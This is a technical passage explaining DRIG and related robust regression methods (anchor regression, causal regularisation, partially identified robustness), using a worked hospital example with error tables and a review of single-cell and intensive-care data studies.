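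Take two equally weighted hospitals. The first follows the three-variable model. In the second, severity also has a random shift with mean 0 and variance 4, independent of everything else. The best coefficients on X1 and X2 always sum to 1 here, so let w be the weight on temperature (X2). The error is (1 − w)² + w² in the first hospital and 5·(1 − w)² + w² in the second. The objective is therefore

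(1 + 2γ)·(1 − w)² + w²,

and its minimum is at w = (1 + 2γ)/(2 + 2γ). For γ = 5 this is 11/12, the weight that the first case gave for a severity shift with a mean square of up to 10.

| Predictor of Y | Weight on X2 | No shift | Mean square 4 | Mean square 10 | Mean square 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (parent-based) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 101 |
| Reference regression (γ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 25.50 |
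| Pooled regression (γ = 1) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 6.88 |
| DRIG (γ = 5) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| X2 (inverted-effect) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pooled regression is optimal for a shift with a mean square of 2, because half the patients come from the unshifted hospital and the second hospital's shift has a mean square of 4. Optimal protection against the second hospital's shift requires γ = 2, so pooled regression isn't the best predictor even for the shift in its own training data.

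### The protected set of shifts

The guarantee follows from a short argument about second moments:

1. Collect the noise terms of all variables, including any shifts, in a vector v. In a linear model, the error of a predictor is a fixed combination uᵀv, where u depends on the coefficients b. In the three-variable model, u = (1 − b1 − b2, 1 − b2, −b2).
2. The mean squared error is therefore uᵀE[vvᵀ]u.
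3. Let S_e be the matrix E[vvᵀ] in training environment e, and let M = S_0 + γ·Σ ω_e·(S_e − S_0). Suppose that E[vvᵀ] is at most M at test time, meaning that M − E[vvᵀ] has no negative eigenvalues. The error is then at most uᵀMu, and equals it when E[vvᵀ] = M.
4. Since R_e = uᵀS_e·u, the bound uᵀMu is exactly the DRIG objective.

DRIG thus minimises the worst-case risk over all test distributions whose noise has a second-moment matrix of at most M. Shen and colleagues state this for linear predictors, but no nonlinear predictor has a lower worst-case risk, because the least favourable distribution is again normal.

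In the hospital example with γ = 5, M is diagonal with entries 1, 11 and 1. The mean square of severity's noise can therefore rise from 1 to 11, whether through a constant shift, a random shift or more scatter. However, as long as exposure and the thermometers' noise keep their variances, the shift must be uncorrelated with both. This excludes the fifth case, because raising the coefficient on exposure from 1 to 3 adds 2·X1 to severity, and 2·X1 is correlated with exposure.

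The guarantee also assumes a proper reference environment, with S_0 at most S_e for every e. This means that every linear combination of the noise terms has its smallest mean square in the reference environment. The condition holds for the noise terms exactly when it holds for the recorded covariates and outcome, so an analyst can check it in the training data. It can fail when an intervention removes variation, for example when a clerk enters the same temperature for every patient. It always fails if the environments differ only in the coefficient on exposure.

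If no environment qualifies as the reference, DRIG uses whichever one has the smallest error for the given predictor. Shen and colleagues prove that the guarantee can still hold under weaker conditions. They generated 10,000 random sets of three environments without a proper reference, and 3,480 met these conditions.

### When the causal coefficients are optimal

The predictor that DRIG approaches as γ grows depends on which equation shifted in training. In the hospital example, severity shifted, so the weight on temperature approaches 1 and DRIG approaches the inverted-effect predictor. If the thermometers in the second hospital had shifted instead, the weight would be 1/(2 + 2γ), and DRIG would approach the parent-based predictor. If both equations shift independently with variance 4, the weight is 1/2 for every γ, and the worst-case risk of (1 + 2γ)/2 grows without limit.

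In the limit of large γ, DRIG is limited to predictors whose average loss gradient over all environments equals their gradient in the reference environment, which explains the method's name. It selects the one with the lowest error in the reference environment. Shen and colleagues describe DRIG as a compromise between ordinary regression and causal prediction. This description fits when the training shifts affect all the covariates but not the outcome or any hidden variable, because the limit is then the causal coefficients.

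The paper first states that the causal coefficients are optimal over a set of test shifts in which the outcome's noise has a finite mean square and finite average products with the covariates' noise. The proof separates the risk caused by the covariates' noise from the rest. If the covariates can shift without limit, the first part is infinite in the worst case for every predictor except the one with the causal coefficients, for which it is zero. The proof also requires an upper bound on the rest that holds for every shift in the set, and finiteness for each shift doesn't guarantee one. For example, if the set contains severity shifts of every finite size, the causal coefficients also have infinite worst-case risk.

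Another result in the appendix includes the missing bound. It assumes that the covariates can shift by any amount, and that the outcome's shift is independent of its usual noise and has a mean square of at most a fixed constant c. The causal coefficients are then optimal, and their worst-case risk is σ² + c, where σ² is the variance of the outcome's usual noise. This agrees with the fourth case's result for unlimited thermometer errors and limited shifts in severity. In the hospital example the thermometers never shift, so a hospital that used the causal coefficients would discard a reliable measurement.

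### An example with a hidden common cause

In the paper's example from the first case, Y is 2X plus noise, and the causal coefficient's error is no longer constant once Y shifts too. In the reference environment, X is pure noise. Both noise terms have variance 1, and their covariance of 0.5 represents a hidden common cause. In the second environment, X and Y have extra shifts with mean squares 1.25 and 0.06, and the average product of the shifts is 0.15. At test strength α, these three numbers are multiplied by α/2. With two equally weighted environments and γ = 5, the protected set extends exactly to strength 5.

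A predictor with coefficient 2 + d has an error equal to Y's noise minus d times X's noise. At strength 5, these noises have mean squares of 1.15 and 4.125 and an average product of 0.875, so the mean squared error is

1.15 − 1.75·d + 4.125·d².

The table includes group distributionally robust optimisation, a method that minimises the largest error in any training environment.

| Method | Coefficient on X | Strength 0 | Strength 5 | Strength 20 |
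|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient | 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| Reference regression | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 2.98 |
| Pooled regression | 2.35 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.87 |
| Smallest largest training error | 2.29 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.57 |
| DRIG (γ = 5) | 2.21 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

Most of DRIG's advantage over the causal coefficient comes from the hidden common cause, which makes X more informative about Y than that coefficient implies. If the two noise terms were uncorrelated in the reference environment, DRIG's error at strength 5 would be 1.12, barely below the causal coefficient's 1.15. The shift in Y is also small compared with the shift in X, so the example is weak evidence about large interventions on the outcome.

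Shen and colleagues also simulated data with ten covariates, drawing 10,000 observations from each of four training environments, one of them undisturbed. They measured the largest error over 20 test environments, whose shifts were up to ten times as strong as in training. When every variable shifted, predicting with the causal coefficients did much worse than the other methods.

### Anchor regression and shifts of the mean

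Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and others published in 2021, is an older method with the same aim. An anchor is a recorded variable that none of the other variables affects, such as the hospital a patient attends. If the anchor is the environment, the method minimises

Σ ω_e·[variance of the error in e + γ·(average error in e)²].

With γ = 1 this is pooled regression, and a larger γ penalises predictors that are too high or too low on average in some environment. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective if the environments differ from an unshifted reference only in their means.

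Suppose severity in the second hospital is higher by a constant 2, which also has a mean square of 4. If the regressions have no constant term, both methods with γ = 5 put a weight of 11/12 on temperature. In the original example, however, the shift was random with mean 0. Every predictor then has an average error of 0 in both hospitals, so the penalty is 0 and anchor regression gives the same predictor as pooled regression for every γ. Its error for a test shift with mean square 10 is 1.25, compared with 0.92 for DRIG. In the example with a hidden common cause, some of the shift is in the means, and anchor regression's error is in between, at 1.01 for strength 5.

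DRIG can also need fewer environments than anchor regression. Anchor regression can use one environment with shifted means to increase its protection in one direction, whereas DRIG can obtain protection in all directions from one environment in which the noise of every variable increases. Anchor regression needs at least as many environments as covariates to recover the causal coefficients, while two can be enough for DRIG.

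### Causal regularisation without a reference environment

DRIG's guarantee depends on a linear structural model and, in its basic form, on a reference environment. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. It directly compares the second moments of the covariates and the outcome across two environments.

Let G be the difference between the covariates' second-moment matrices in the two environments, and let Z be the difference between the average products of each covariate with the outcome. Let b* solve G·b* = Z. The method minimises

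(average error in the two environments) + (γ/2)·(b − b*)ᵀ|G|(b − b*),

where |G| is G with its negative eigenvalues made positive. Berarducci and colleagues prove that this equals the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second moments stay within a bound that grows with γ. No assumption about the causes of Y is necessary, although the predictor has a causal interpretation only under extra conditions.

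In the hospital example, b* has a coefficient of 1 on temperature, and the method gives the same predictor as DRIG with γ + 1 in place of γ. The methods differ when neither hospital is a reference. Suppose severity has an added shift of variance 4 in one hospital, and the thermometers have added noise of variance 2 in the other. Temperature then has a variance of 7 in the first hospital and 5 in the second. Its average product with severity is 6 in the first and 2 in the second, so b* has a coefficient of (6 − 2)/(7 − 5) = 2 on temperature.

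As γ grows, the predictor approaches 2·X2 − X1, which has errors of 9 and 13 in the two training hospitals. Pooled regression has errors of 1.16 and 1.24. DRIG with γ = 5 doesn't have its usual guarantee here, but it gives temperature a weight of 0.59 and has an error of 1.20 in both hospitals.

The theorem of Berarducci and colleagues still holds in this example, but its guarantee covers the wrong changes. Its set of distributions expands in a direction where temperature rises only half as much as severity, which happened in neither hospital. Without a structural model, the set doesn't have to correspond to shifts in particular equations. Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, which could avoid the damage by selecting γ = 0, which gives the pooled regression.

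Comparing second moments can also fail to detect a shift in the outcome. If the hospitals record only exposure, a change in severity leaves both G and Z at zero, and the protected set stays the same for every γ. DRIG's predictor doesn't change with γ either, but its objective rises to 1 + 2γ, so the hospital can at least see the risk.

### Shifts outside the learned set

If severity shifts by more than the hospital planned for, DRIG's error rises gradually. With γ = 5, the error is (A² + 122)/144 for a shift of mean square A². This is larger than the error from predicting with X2 alone only when A² is above 22, which is more than twice the planned limit. For general γ in this example, the threshold is 2 + 4γ.

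A shift in a new direction can do much more harm. Suppose the thermometers read 3 too high in the new hospital, although they were reliable in both training hospitals:

| Predictor of Y | Error when thermometers read 3 too high |
|---|---|
| X1 (parent-based) | 1 |
| Reference regression (γ = 0) | 2.75 |
| Pooled regression (γ = 1) | 5.69 |
| DRIG (γ = 5) | 8.41 |

Raising γ makes the error larger because DRIG moves weight to the covariate that happened to be stable in training. A shift in exposure is also outside the protected set, but it doesn't affect the error because the coefficients sum to 1.

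A direction can also involve several equations. Suppose severity was 2 higher in the second training hospital and its thermometers also read 2 too high. As in the fourth case, equal shifts cancel in the average of X1 and X2, so DRIG chooses this average for every γ. The average predicts badly if the shifts have opposite signs in the new hospital, because the cancellation depends on the shifts being related as they were in training.

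Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study prediction when test shifts can take directions absent from training. Their model has hidden common causes but allows shifts only in the covariates. Several causal models can fit the training data equally well but imply different errors after a shift in a new direction. The researchers propose minimising the largest error over all these models and over the shifts.

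In the three-variable model, suppose an analyst has only undisturbed data and considers a second explanation in which temperature affects severity, with X2 = X1 + noise of variance 2 and Y = (X1 + X2)/2 + noise of variance 1/2. If the noise is normal, this alternative gives the same training distribution as the original model. But if an intervention raises X2 by 3, severity doesn't change in the original model and rises by 1.5 in the alternative.

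| Predictor of Y | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| (3·X1 + X2)/4 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The last predictor has the smallest worst-case error over the two models, even though it isn't the best choice for either.

Kostin and colleagues prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal in this setting. On gene-expression data, their proposed predictor generalised better than these methods, and the gap grew as more of the test data came from environments unlike those in training. Their model excludes interventions on the outcome, so how the predictor would perform under them is an open question.

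### Choosing the strength of protection

If a hospital has no data from the place where it will use the predictor, it has to choose γ by judgement. The same γ can cover shifts of different sizes, depending on the environments and their weights. With eleven equally weighted environments, one undisturbed and the others each shifting a different variable, γ must be 11 to cover even one training shift at full strength. It's therefore safer to first choose the largest shift to allow for in each equation and then work out γ from that.

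Stronger protection also requires more data. Shen and colleagues' finite-sample theorem gives a bound on the error in estimating the worst-case risk that is proportional to γ·√(p/n), where p is the number of covariates and n is the sample size of the smallest environment.

Covariates from the new environment can help, as in the fifth case. An extension called DRIG-A chooses one multiplier for each training environment so that the combined training moments match the new ones as closely as possible. In the hospital example, a severity shift of mean square 10 raises the variance of temperature from 3 to 13, and matching this variance gives γ = 5. But extra thermometer noise of variance 10 would also raise it to 13. DRIG-A would again put a weight of 11/12 on temperature, and its error would be 9.25. A few patients with known severity would distinguish the two situations, because severity has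 a variance of 12 in the first and 2 in the second. DRIG-A can also use such labels.

A second extension, DRIG-A+, replaces γ with a matrix, so the protection can grow by different amounts in different directions. It estimates most of this matrix from unlabelled covariates and only one number from labelled cases. Shen and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the variances, DRIG-A+ has a lower expected error than ordinary regression on the new environment's data when there are few enough labelled cases and enough unlabelled ones.

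### Single-cell and intensive-care data

The larger of the paper's two data studies uses measurements of gene activity in single human cells, from an experiment that altered one gene at a time. It takes the ten most active genes after preprocessing and predicts the activity of one from that of the other nine. The training data had 11,485 unaltered cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells. Each environment had a different one of the ten genes altered, so one of them intervened directly on the outcome.

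The experiment had altered other genes in hundreds of further environments. For testing, the researchers chose the 50 on which regression fitted to unaltered cells did worst. DRIG's largest error on these fell as γ increased and changed little once γ was above 5. Anchor regression improved in a similar way but generally had larger errors, and minimising the largest training error did worse than either. DRIG's advantage over anchor regression suggests that the alterations changed the variances of gene activity as well as the means.

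The selection favours strong protection because it keeps only environments where unprotected regression fails. When the researchers examined individual environments, DRIG's error rose steadily with γ in some and fell before rising in others. The study therefore doesn't show that a hospital expecting mostly mild shifts can use a large γ without increasing its error.

We also learn little from the experiment about effects of the outcome. Altering the outcome gene barely increased the variance of the other genes, and the researchers chose it because it probably affects none of them. It was the only gene whose variance was consistently higher in altered cells than in unaltered ones. This higher variance is a reason to doubt the reference assumption, but it doesn't disprove it, because the assumption concerns mean squares rather than variances.

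*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) used the same experimental setup and combined DRIG with a second penalty. If Y is a function of its parents plus independent noise, the parent-based predictor has the same mean squared error for high predictions as for low ones. The penalty measures departures from this pattern within each environment. The combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

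The added penalty protects against changes in the covariates that leave the distribution of Y given all covariates fixed, so it doesn't cover interventions on Y. It can even conflict with protection against them. In the undisturbed three-variable model with normal noise, taking X2 at face value as the prediction gives a mean squared error of 2/3 + x²/9 among patients with a reading of x. The penalty therefore discourages using X2 this way, although this predictor is minimax when severity can shift without limit. It doesn't discourage X1 or the average of X1 and X2, so it doesn't help choose between them.

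In their second study, Shen and colleagues predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. They trained on data from 784 patients in four regions of the United States, treating each region as an environment, and tested on data from 67 patients at a hospital in Boston. Of the 31 covariates, 17 were measurements and patient characteristics, and 14 recorded whether a value was missing.

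DRIG had a lower test error than pooled regression, but anchor regression and minimising the largest training error did not. The reference assumption didn't hold in these data, so the basic theorem doesn't explain the result. With one test hospital and 67 patients, the differences between methods could be partly due to chance.
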